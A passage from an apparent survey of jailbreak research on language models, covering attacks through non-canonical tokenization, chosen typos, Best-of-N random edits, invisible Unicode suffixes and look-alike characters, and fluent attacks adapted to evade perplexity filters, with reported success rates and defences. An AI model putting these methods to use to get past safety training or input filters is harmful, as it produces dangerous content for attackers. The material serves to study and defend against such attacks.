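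### What a success or a failure establishes

A successful text attack is the easiest result to interpret. If the typed string produces the intended tokens and the reply is actually harmful, the model is vulnerable both to text and to embeddings in the same positions.

A failed text attack shows only that this search, with this objective and budget, found nothing. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The failure is stronger evidence of robustness when the search is good, and a known-answer test can measure this by counting how many planted solutions the search finds. If an attack finds 11% of them, its failure on the real problem is almost no evidence of robustness. Even an attack that finds nearly all of them provides only some evidence, because the planted problems may be easier than the real one.

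Success with unconstrained embeddings shows that safety training has not removed the model's ability to produce the harmful output, and that someone who holds the weights can get it. This is already a complete attack on an open-weight model. If people can reach the model only through text, it remains unclear whether any prompt would produce the same output, but the result is a reason to search harder for one. Models that accept images are an exception, since a user who can upload a picture controls a nearly continuous input without having the weights.

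The most valuable result would be a proof that no unconstrained embeddings in a given slot can break the model, because it would also rule out any text in that slot. But a failed gradient search doesn't prove that no such embeddings exist, and the first test of circuit breakers shows how misleading a low attack success rate can be. Even a proof would cover only that slot, so an attacker could still write a longer prompt or reword the request.

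An evaluator can catch some bad embedding tests with little effort. The evaluator can start the embedding search from the token embeddings of a text jailbreak that works on the model, and keep the best input found. The search then begins with a success, so it can't score below the text attack. If an embedding attack with the same positions and the same judge does score lower, its failures should not count as evidence that the model is robust until someone has fixed the search.

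## Experiments with character edits and alternative tokenizations

GCG and most of the other searches described so far choose tokens, but a chat service usually accepts only text. An attack that works when a researcher feeds tokens directly into a model may therefore fail when someone types it.

### Token sequences that nobody can type

The Llama 3 tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". Its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so a token search can output "peng" followed by "uin". If the attacker decodes these tokens and enters the resulting text, the tokenizer produces "p" and "enguin" again.

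Most attack software guards against this by decoding the suffix to text, tokenizing the text again, and discarding the suffix if the tokens have changed. This catches "peng" followed by "uin" within a suffix. It can miss merges between the request and the suffix, as in the earlier "greater" example, because the suffix passes when tested by itself. It can also miss merges between the suffix and the chat template, if the template continues with ordinary characters.

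*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a software toolbox that closes this gap by tokenizing the whole conversation at once. Its check rejected 56.4% of 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs as impossible to type, while an existing implementation already rejected 54.7%. The difference of 1.7 percentage points, which the paper rounds to 2%, is about four of the 250 candidates in an average run, and it affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed existing filters were impossible to type.

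Token sequences that the tokenizer would never produce from text can make an attack's measured success rate too high or too low. If the researcher feeds the winning tokens directly to the model, the test may count a success that no one could reproduce by typing. If the researcher first decodes the tokens and retokenizes the text, the attack may fail on a model that it would have broken if the search had excluded such sequences.

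The toolbox also fixes misaligned whitespace and wrong end-of-turn tokens. With the same model weights, requests and attack algorithm, the tokenization corrections together raised success rates by up to 28% on some models. The paper doesn't specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points, which from a baseline of 50% would mean 64% or 78%, respectively. The figure covers all the corrections, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reachability check. It suggests that some earlier GCG tests made models look safer than they were because the software prepared the input incorrectly.

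### One string, many token sequences

Unreachable sequences also include every non-canonical way of splitting ordinary text into tokens. There are 64 ways to cut a seven-letter word like "penguin" into consecutive pieces, and each is a valid tokenization if all its pieces are in the vocabulary. The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) tested whether changing only how a harmful request is split into tokens could get it past safety training. They first checked that models still understand unusual splits. They asked 15 multiple-choice questions, sampling 128 splits at each distance from the canonical one, and accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew.

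In a larger test with a similar result, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance across 20 benchmarks when the text was split into tokens at random, and up to 90.8% when every character was its own token. They attribute this robustness to instruction tuning. Models without it also understand the text, but they treat the unusual splits as misspellings and imitate them until the output becomes nonsense. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the effect varies widely by language, model and task, so results from English may not carry over to other languages.

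AdvTok, the attack by Geh and colleagues, is a greedy search over ways to split a text into tokens. The distance from one split to another is the number of new tokens, so going from "p", "enguin" to "peng", "uin" is a distance of 2. At each step, the search tests every split at distance 2 from the current one and keeps the one that makes a chosen compliant opening most probable. It can test them all because their number grows at most with the square of the number of tokens. Geh and colleagues prove that such steps can lead from any split of a text to any other.

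They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, a judge that gives each reply between 0 and 1 depending on how well it answers the harmful request. These are the average scores on AdvBench:

| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, canonical split | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| AdvTok | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
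| AutoDAN with AdvTok's split of the request | 0.099 | 0.390 | 0.670 |

On Llama 3, changing the split with AdvTok scored far higher than adding text with GCG or AutoDAN, but on Gemma 2, AutoDAN scored much higher than AdvTok. The last row reuses splits that AdvTok found for the bare request, so a search that optimised the split and the added text together might score higher. On Llama 3, adding AutoDAN's text reduced AdvTok's score by nearly two thirds, and Geh and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have included known jailbreaks. The models have only 1 to 7 billion parameters. The changed splits also helped harmful requests get past separate safety classifiers.

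This is probably because pre-training uses so much text that a model learns what many unusual splits mean, while safety training uses comparatively little data, all with canonical splits. Refusal therefore carries over less well to unusual splits.

Almost no users of a hosted model can carry out this attack, because a service that accepts strings always produces the canonical split. AdversariaLLM's check would also reject all of AdvTok's noncanonical splits. An attacker would need the model's probabilities for the search, and would have to run the model or find a service that accepts token numbers. Such a service could remove the unusual splits by decoding and retokenizing the input, although this loses information when two tokens stand for the same string, as happens with "q" in Gemma 2.

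Like an embedding attack, AdvTok adds little to what people who run the model themselves can already do. The experiment is more useful as a clean test of safety training, because the model's behaviour changes even though the text of the request stays the same.

### Training on random splits

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* tested a defence against such attacks by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. One version was trained on canonical splits and others on random ones. The attack searched for the split of each question that most favoured a wrong answer.

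Both kinds of training gave about 94% accuracy on canonical questions. Under attack, the canonically trained model got 6.1% right, while the model trained with the best random method named in that comparison got 69.6%. Random splits did much less damage than splits chosen by the attack, lowering the canonically trained model's accuracy by about 30 points.

The method of choosing random splits during training also affected robustness. An earlier method, StochasTok, repeatedly cuts a token into two smaller tokens, so it misses some splits that an attacker can use. For example, suppose "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution" are tokens, but "revol" and "volution" are not. StochasTok can't produce the three-part split because either first cut would leave a piece that isn't in the vocabulary. Sampling evenly from all splits at a given distance can produce it, and models trained that way held up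 better under attack.

A variant that needs no further training puts ten solved examples with random splits into the prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this raised accuracy on randomly split letter questions from 72.3% to 80.7%. The gains on general-knowledge questions were small.

The researchers also derive an upper limit on how far a one-layer transformer's output can move. The limit grows with the square root of the number of token edits and depends on the size of the model's weights, but not on how the training text was split, so the evidence for random splitting comes from the experiments.

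Those experiments measured correct answers, not refusals, and letter puzzles are probably unusually sensitive to tokenization. Training a model to refuse harmful requests under random splits would test the idea on jailbreaks more directly. A service that only accepts strings doesn't need this defence against AdvTok, but it might still benefit, because misspelled words also reach the model in unfamiliar pieces.

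### How one typo changes the tokens

A typist can't choose how the tokenizer splits a word, but can force a different split by changing a letter. If the vocabulary contains all the single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution", the word "revolution" is one token. Deleting the "i" forces the tokenizer to build "revoluton" from "re", "v", "ol", "u", "t", "o" and "n".

This single edit replaces one vector with seven others and shifts every later token by six positions. As with an added suffix, no ball around the original embeddings contains the new input. Yet a reader will hardly notice the typo, and a capable model can usually still identify the word.

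*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) compared random character edits to a harmful request with random strings inserted into it. For nearly all the models tested, the character edits raised the success rate by at least 10% on average, in some cases by at least about twice as much as the inserted strings did. The paper proposes that tokenization explains the difference, because editing the request's letters changes its own tokens, while an inserted string leaves most of them intact. This fits AdvTok's results, where only the split into tokens changed. But a typo changes both the spelling and the split, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

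### Chosen typos and spelling correction

Charmer, the character attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues mentioned earlier, searches for damaging typos instead of drawing them at random. It first puts a space at every position in turn to find where a change hurts the classifier's performance most. It then tries every character at the most sensitive positions, keeps the most damaging edit, and repeats the process on the edited text.

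Charmer fooled BERT classifiers on 98.5% of news items with an average of 3.7 edits, and on 100% of film reviews with an average of 1.5. It was limited to 20 edits for news texts and 10 for others. A faster version attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, prompted to act as a classifier, and succeeded between 93.5% and 97.1% of the time on three tasks, with roughly two edits on average. GCG needed far larger changes to jailbreak the same model, but changing a classification from "positive" to "negative" only requires one label to score higher than the other, and the model has had no safety training to resist that.

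Spelling correction is the obvious defence. Pruthi and colleagues (2019) proposed putting a word-recognition model in front of the classifier to guess which word each misspelling stands for. Jones and colleagues (2020) instead gave similarly spelled words the same code, so that many typos would make no difference to the classifier.

The original tests of both defences restricted the attacker. An attack could not change the first or last letter of a word, touch words shorter than four letters, edit the same word twice, or use anything but lowercase English letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer on film reviews with and without these rules:

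| Defence | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Attack success under the rules | Attack success without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Word recognition (Pruthi and colleagues) | 88.5% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Shared codes (Jones and colleagues) | 83.9% | 1.0% | 100% |

Shared codes stopped nearly every attack that followed the rules, but neither defence stopped any attack once the rules were removed. Dropping only the rule about lowercase letters raised the attack's success rate against shared codes from 1.0% to 98.1%. Without the rules, Charmer needed an average of 1.3 edits against the word-recognition defence, fewer than the 1.5 it needed against no defence. An attacker has no reason to follow such rules, since people easily understand text with a stray space or a wrong first letter.

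Training on attacked text worked better, but only against the kind of attack used in training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on Charmer's one-character edits, which cut the success rate of one-character attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%. An attack that replaces whole words still succeeded 95.2% of the time, the same as after ordinary training. Training on word replacements cut the word attack's success rate to 71.4%, but character attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time, slightly more often than after ordinary training. Accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 92.4% to 87.2% with training on character edits and to 80.9% with training on word replacements.

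### Invisible and look-alike characters

Some character edits change the tokens without changing how the text looks. Gao and colleagues credit Boucher and colleagues (2022) with introducing a broad class of these attacks and showing that they degrade translation systems, toxicity classifiers and search engines. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which applies the idea to source code, sorts them into four kinds:

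- Invisible characters add something to the string that displays nothing.
- Look-alikes replace a letter with one from elsewhere in Unicode that has the same shape.
- Reordering characters make the screen show text in a different order from the one in which it is stored.
- Deletion characters, such as backspace, hide other characters from view.

In older models such as BERT, the vocabulary often has no entry for an unfamiliar character. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) uses such characters to attack systems that check claims against evidence. It explains that an altered word becomes an "unknown" token or a string of wrong fragments. The attack tended to alter names and main verbs, effectively hiding them from the classifier.

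Newer tokenizers can encode any character, so an attacker can use invisible characters as a suffix. Gao and colleagues appended variation selectors, 256 Unicode characters that normally choose between versions of a symbol, such as a plain and a coloured tick. After an ordinary letter they display nothing. A random search changed a few at a time and kept changes that made a compliant first token more likely. They tested 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge:

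| Model | Plain request | Random invisible suffix | Optimised invisible suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

Most of the attack's effect clearly came from the search. Random selectors had some effect on Vicuna and Mistral and almost none on the two Llama models.

The attack has little freedom per token because most selectors become a fixed block of three or four tokens that the attacker can't change separately. Each selector carries 8 bits, while four freely chosen tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary would carry about 60. Gao and colleagues compensated by using long suffixes, with around a thousand selectors, or more than 3,000 tokens. 800 selectors carry 6,400 bits, compared with about 300 for a 20-token GCG suffix. The suffixes are invisible on the screen, but they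 are among the largest edits in any experiment described so far.

When *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) sent messages with invisible and look-alike characters over SMS and its successor, RCS, the characters arrived intact and the messages looked the same on Android and iOS phones. Those messages were built to evade spam filters. Gao and colleagues report that their method also works for hiding instructions in text that another person will give to a model.

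A service can undo some of these edits before tokenizing by using Unicode normalization, which converts equivalent characters to a standard form. Its broader version, NFKC, turns full-width and mathematical letters into ordinary ones. Both kinds of letters appear among the attacks in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025). But NFKC doesn't change a Cyrillic "а", which looks just like the Latin letter, and it doesn't remove variation selectors.

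Deleting the selectors is a separate step that would completely undo the attack by Gao and colleagues, because it turns the prompt back into the plain request. Success rates should then return to those in the first column of the table, 0% on three models and 12% on Mistral. Look-alike characters are harder to filter. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of confusable characters, but replacing every Cyrillic letter with its Latin look-alike would corrupt ordinary Russian. A filter could instead act only on words that mix alphabets. Deleting all invisible characters would also damage ordinary text, because some writing systems use them to control how letters join. Experiments would need to measure directly how much ordinary text such filters damage and how many jailbreaks they stop when attackers know about them.

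### Random edits and many tries

The simplest character attack, Best-of-N, makes a new set of changes to the original request for each try instead of searching. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) scrambled letters, changed capitals at random and altered some characters.

The experiments used 159 requests from HarmBench. Within 10,000 tries, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unedited try succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini. With 100 tries, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests for Claude and 50% for GPT-4o, where 100 tries cost about $9. People reviewed every reply that the automatic judge flagged, which should remove most false successes, but they counted partial answers as successes.

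The attack also reached a 52% success rate on Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, a defence that a single GCG suffix had beaten 2.5% of the time. Each typo-ridden prompt is much weaker than an optimised suffix, but the attack compensates by making 10,000 attempts.

Some of this success is luck, because a model that samples its words will occasionally comply with a request it normally refuses. Hughes and colleagues measured this by sending the unedited requests 500 times. With the same number of tries, the edited requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often on the three models they highlight. The attack also worked at a sampling temperature of zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from the replies, though success rates fell by between 0.7 and 27.7 points. The edits therefore matter, but few of the successful prompts are reliable. When the researchers sent successful text prompts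 again at the normal temperature, they got a harmful reply between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model.

If each random edit of a request succeeds with probability $p$, then the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 63% after 1,000 tries and almost 100% after 10,000. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, the chance is only about 10% even after 10,000 tries. The overall success rate averages over requests with very different values of $p$, and the spread of those values determines how the rate grows with more tries.

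Hughes and colleagues found that a power law, $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, described this growth well, where ASR is the attack success rate. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of $p$ follows roughly a bell curve across requests, so the exponent slowly changes as $N$ grows. This five-parameter model, fitted with up to 100 altered prompts per request, predicted the results at 10,000 on open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The choice between the two models matters to a developer who can test only a few tries and wants to estimate how often an attacker would succeed with many more.

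Biroli's model also allows for asking the same altered prompt $M$ times. If $p_a$ is the chance of success with one particular alteration $a$, the success rate for a request becomes

$$1-\left[\,\mathbb{E}_a\,(1-p_a)^M\right]^N,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over alterations. Trying a good alteration again can be worth more than moving on at once, and Biroli finds that the most efficient attack sometimes uses more than one reply per prompt.

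Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the embeddings instead of changing characters, but the same kind of formula also fit the results of character edits. This is a rare case where continuous and typed attacks behave alike, probably because the formula assumes only that tries are independent, whatever each one changes. The similar fit doesn't show that the two are equally strong, because Biroli set the noise level so that a typical try would succeed 1 to 5% of the time.

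A perfect spelling corrector would reduce Best-of-N to sending the plain request repeatedly. Based on the 500-try comparison, that would remove between about 70% and 95% of the successes. A real corrector would miss some edits, and Charmer's results suggest that an attacker could learn which ones. Limiting how often someone can retry a refused request would help regardless of the type of edit, and a perplexity filter may also flag scrambled spelling.

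### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

The Best-of-N success rates come from 2024 models, and Biroli's 2026 experiments also used open models from 2024, such as Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. These results don't establish how often random typos would break the strongest models of late 2026.

The nearest evidence comes from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that tested four leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, including role-play frames, fake earlier turns and 17 ways of transforming the text or converting it to another medium, one of which replaces letters with look-alikes. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts, and called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

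| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These totals don't isolate the effect of look-alike characters, because each jailbreak could combine a transformation with several other techniques. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies, and a jailbreak that worked on half the requests would not have counted as universal. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that fixed, widely known tricks no longer work reliably on every model, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who sends thousands of misspelled versions of one request and needs only one to work.

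## Experiments that require the attack to read like ordinary text

An attacker's edit can produce text that anyone could type but that looks nothing like normal writing. It can also produce normal-looking text that no longer means the same thing as the original. Abad Rocamora and colleagues illustrate this with three sentences and their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Under GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. A filter that rejects improbable text would therefore reject the typo, which keeps the meaning, before it rejected "This film is bad", which reverses it.

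An experiment can require that people can type the attack, that the text is statistically ordinary, or that it means the same to a reader as the original text. An attack that meets one of these requirements may not meet the others.

Preserving the text's meaning is the most important requirement for attacks on classifiers. If an edit turns a favourable film review into an unfavourable one, the classifier's label should change, so the attack has found no error.

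### What readers make of substituted words

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to translation programs. It requires an attack to keep the meaning of the source sentence while destroying the meaning of the translation. French speakers rated 900 pairs of sentences, each made up of an original and a version with one to three words replaced. The scale ran from 0 (the meaning is completely different or missing) to 5 (the meaning is the same and both sentences are well formed).

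They used the ratings to choose an automatic score. The best one compares short runs of characters, and its correlation with the French ratings was 0.59, which is only moderate. With this score they measured how much of the source sentence survived and what share of the translation's quality was lost. If the two add up to more than 1, the attack damaged the translation more than the source. These are the results for one French-to-English model:

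| Allowed replacements | Source kept | Translation quality lost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| The ten words with the nearest embeddings | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| A misspelling of the same word | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

When the attacker could use any word, the edits damaged the source text about as much as the translation. Only misspellings consistently scored above 1 across the models and languages tested, but they are also the edits a perplexity filter is most likely to catch.

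Morris and colleagues asked readers a similar question about two synonym-swapping attacks on classifiers, TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Readers rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues set. In one case TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's output changed from positive to negative. Readers might well call the altered sentence negative too. When asked to tell TextFooler's sentences from untouched ones, people were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

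Morris and colleagues then required TextFooler to use closer synonyms and to produce sentences that stayed similar to the originals and passed a grammar checker. The average meaning ratings rose to about 4, and people could identify the altered sentences only 58.8% of the time. As described earlier, these rules cut the attack's success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

The synonym rule caused most of that drop. On long film reviews, removing only this rule raised the success rate from 13.9% back to 87.1%, while removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%. TextFooler had mostly succeeded by replacing words with ones that were not really synonyms.

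The strict rules presumably exclude some good synonyms, so the low success rates don't show that classifiers are robust to every rewording that keeps the meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that people could produce many successful word substitutions that preserved the meaning. The reworded texts read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms, but people needed far fewer attempts.

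In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews of at most 50 words, including both originals and versions altered using nine word-substitution attacks. Participants gave the intended label, positive or negative, to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals.

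Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that 28% of the altered texts would fail because readers would assign them to a different class. But readers also mislabelled 11% of the untouched reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Readers correctly labelled 87.5% of the reviews altered by one genetic attack, about the same as for the originals, but only 55.4% of those altered by BAE or CLARE. These two attacks use a language model to choose words that fit the gap, and "bad" often fits a sentence as well as "good" does. The study did not rerun the attacks under stricter rules, so it doesn't measure how much their success rates would fall.

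### Perplexity and the first filters

A suffix doesn't change what a harmful request means, so defenders have instead looked for text that is statistically strange.

The simplest model for measuring this is a bigram model, which predicts each word from the word before it. It needs only counts. If "film" follows "the" in one of every 40 places where "the" occurs, its probability there is 1/40. For a text of $W$ words, the perplexity is

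$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{W}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/(W-1)}.$$

Suppose the three probabilities in "the film was good" are 1/40, 1/5 and 1/40. Their inverses multiply to 8,000, so the perplexity is the cube root of 8,000, which is 20. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Changing the last word to "goodd", with a probability of one in a million, raises the perplexity to about 585.

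The same typo raises perplexity much less in a longer text. If the other 29 word pairs have a perplexity of 20, the typo raises the perplexity of the whole text to only about 29. Many filters therefore also compute perplexity in short windows, so that a long ordinary passage can't hide a short strange one.

Alon and Kamfonas proposed a perplexity filter in 2023. *ArtPrompt* (2024) reuses their method, computing a prompt's perplexity with GPT-2 and rejecting the prompt if it exceeds a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested one filter on whole prompts and another on windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in any plain AdvBench request. The whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of GCG prompts on any of the five models, and the windowed filter caught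 them all.

The filters also flagged an average of 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions. AdvBench requests are short, plain sentences, so real users' prompts easily exceed a threshold based on them. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) still calibrates its filter on harmful requests. Jain and colleagues considered it unacceptable to falsely flag one prompt in ten and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them.

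Jain and colleagues also tried to evade the filters by adding perplexity to GCG's loss. At the largest perplexity weight at which the attack still worked, nearly all prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. A larger weight made the attack less successful than sending the plain request. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped somewhat, but only 32% of prompts passed a filter with a ten-token window. They attributed the difficulty to the weakness of existing searches over text and left open whether a stronger search would get past the filters.

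Two other defences in their study change the prompt instead of rejecting it. In one, ChatGPT paraphrases the prompt before the target model receives it. This should preserve an ordinary instruction but not the exact tokens of an adversarial suffix. Jain and colleagues called the method promising, but because it can make replies worse, they thought it most realistic for prompts that a filter has already flagged. A role-play jailbreak might survive paraphrasing, because a good paraphrase keeps the role-play.

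Retokenization breaks the prompt into smaller tokens. The version in *ArtPrompt* drops 20% of the tokenizer's merges. This disrupts a suffix that relies on particular tokens, but it also splits the request in unusual ways. AdvTok showed that unusual splits can weaken refusals, though random splits should do so less often than splits chosen by an attacker.

### Attacks adapted to a bigram filter

In 2025, Boreiko and colleagues showed that stronger searches could produce jailbreaks that pass a perplexity filter. They built a bigram model by counting pairs of tokens, rather than pairs of words, in one trillion tokens of websites, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and code. They added 1 to every count so that no pair would have a probability of zero. Their filter computes the perplexity of every run of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if the perplexity of any run reaches 38,276. At this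 threshold, the filter accepts 99.9% of ordinary text.

Models that predict a token from several earlier ones were worse than the bigram filter at separating gibberish from ordinary text, because ordinary writing also contains many longer sequences that are missing from the counts. A bigram filter also takes little compute, since it only looks up numbers in a table, and it works the same way with any chat model.

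The tests used 300 HarmBench requests and ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each model had a safety-focused system prompt. Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks, mainly by making each search discard candidates that the filter would reject. The average success rates were:

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
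| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

(The paper prints 0.09 as GCG's average when not adapted, but its results for the ten models average 0.009.)

The filter stops random search and GCG almost completely if they aren't adapted to it, just as the filters of 2023 stopped GCG. Once adapted, both attacks recover most of their success and beat PAIR, which the filter doesn't affect because its fluent prompts already pass.

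These results suggest that a simple filter is not enough to stop gibberish attacks. On Vicuna-13B, adapted GCG still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 70% without the filter. Jain and colleagues had found that their adapted GCG worked poorly on a smaller Vicuna model, and Boreiko and colleagues argue that such results created a false sense of security.

The adapted prompts still don't read like English. For random search on Llama-2-7B, adaptation reduced the median bigram perplexity from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text, so the filter accepts some text that its own bigram model predicts less well than uniform guessing would.

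### How far the bigram results reach

A stricter filter stops many more attacks. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that 95% of ordinary text passed, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B, compared with 63% on the full set of requests at the original threshold. The filters of Jain and colleagues were about this strict, flagging 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Strict filters stop many adapted attacks, but they also block many legitimate requests.

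Even the lenient filter rejects many requests in some languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated the HarmBench requests and found that the filter rejected 0.3% of them in English, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean. The text used for the filter's counts was mostly English, and the tokenizer splits words in some languages into many unusual pieces. A company with customers in Finland would have to rebuild this filter before using it.

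Using the chat model itself to compute perplexity did not make the defence stronger. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, random search succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% with either the bigram filter or a windowed filter based on Llama 2. The attack on the Llama 2 filter needed about 4.5 times as much computation because the search had to run the model to check each candidate. An evaluator with limited compute could mistake that extra computation for robustness.

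The 82% for random search overstates what gibberish can do by itself, because this attack also places the request inside a ready-made template. GCG has no template, so comparing its 24% with PAIR's 13% is a better way to compare gibberish with fluent text. But PAIR's result depends on the model that writes its prompts, here Mixtral-8x7B, released in 2023. A stronger model might do better, as the one trained by Nasr and colleagues did against circuit breakers.

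Boreiko and colleagues checked their judge against 2,000 replies they had labelled by hand. It agreed with their labels on 92% of the replies, wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones and missed 18% of the harmful ones. If these error rates were the same for every attack, correcting for them would put GCG's success rate at about 26% and PAIR's at about 12%, a slightly wider gap than the uncorrected one. The rate for random search may be more inflated, because the researchers judged up to ten of its prompts for each request.

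The models were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024. Newer versions were not consistently safer. Adapted random search succeeded 63% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 96% on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Fluent attacks with high success rates

Fluent attacks have since become much stronger than PAIR was in that comparison. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's. A filter set at a perplexity of 1,000 reduced GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 1.0%, but reduced the rate for a set of the new suffixes only from 76.9% to 76.0%. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly found that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against a beam search that produced gibberish, but poorly against readable attacks. It also warned that code, web addresses and mathematics can set off false alarms.

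An attacker can lower perplexity without making the text more natural. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested malicious documents that had higher perplexity than clean ones. Repeating the content within a document reduced its perplexity to 14.4, below the average for clean documents, because a language model easily predicts text it has just processed. A filter that flags only high perplexity would pass such a document, although a person would notice the repetition.

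*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion language model to search for fluent jailbreaks. A diffusion model fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides, whereas an ordinary chat model uses only the words before. The diffusion model generates tokens that fit the rest of the prompt, and the attack keeps those that make the target model more likely to begin a compliant reply. The attack needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients.

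Turbal and colleagues set their filter to pass 90% of real user prompts, so it was far stricter than the bigram filter. With the filter on, the HarmBench judge gave these success rates on 48 requests:

| Model | Greedy Coordinate Diffusion | Inpainting | AutoDAN | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 23% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 85% | 92% | 25% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 90% | 96% | 42% | 0% |
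| Llama-3-70B | 71% | 29% | 0% | 21% | 0% |

In inpainting, an earlier diffusion attack, the model starts from a harmful reply and fills in a prompt that could have led to it. The filter did not lower the success rate of any of the four fluent attacks. Without the filter, GCG succeeded 69% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 77% on Mistral.

Turbal and colleagues did not adapt GCG to the filter, so GCG's zero success rates don't show that gibberish attacks must fail against it. They also limited every attack to one hour per request and compressed the target models to save memory, which seems to have hurt GCG in particular. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 25% of the time without compression and never with it. The new attack also had an advantage because it built a pool of at least eight candidate prompts, scored the model's replies to them and submitted the best prompt.

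Even so, the new attack succeeds far more often on the two Llama models than the older fluent attacks did, and a test on 98 requests gave similar results. Fluent attacks probably did badly in the 2025 comparison because their searches were weak, rather than because fluent jailbreaks were rare. By the earlier estimate for English, the new attack's 80-token prompts carry roughly as many bits as a 20-token gibberish suffix.

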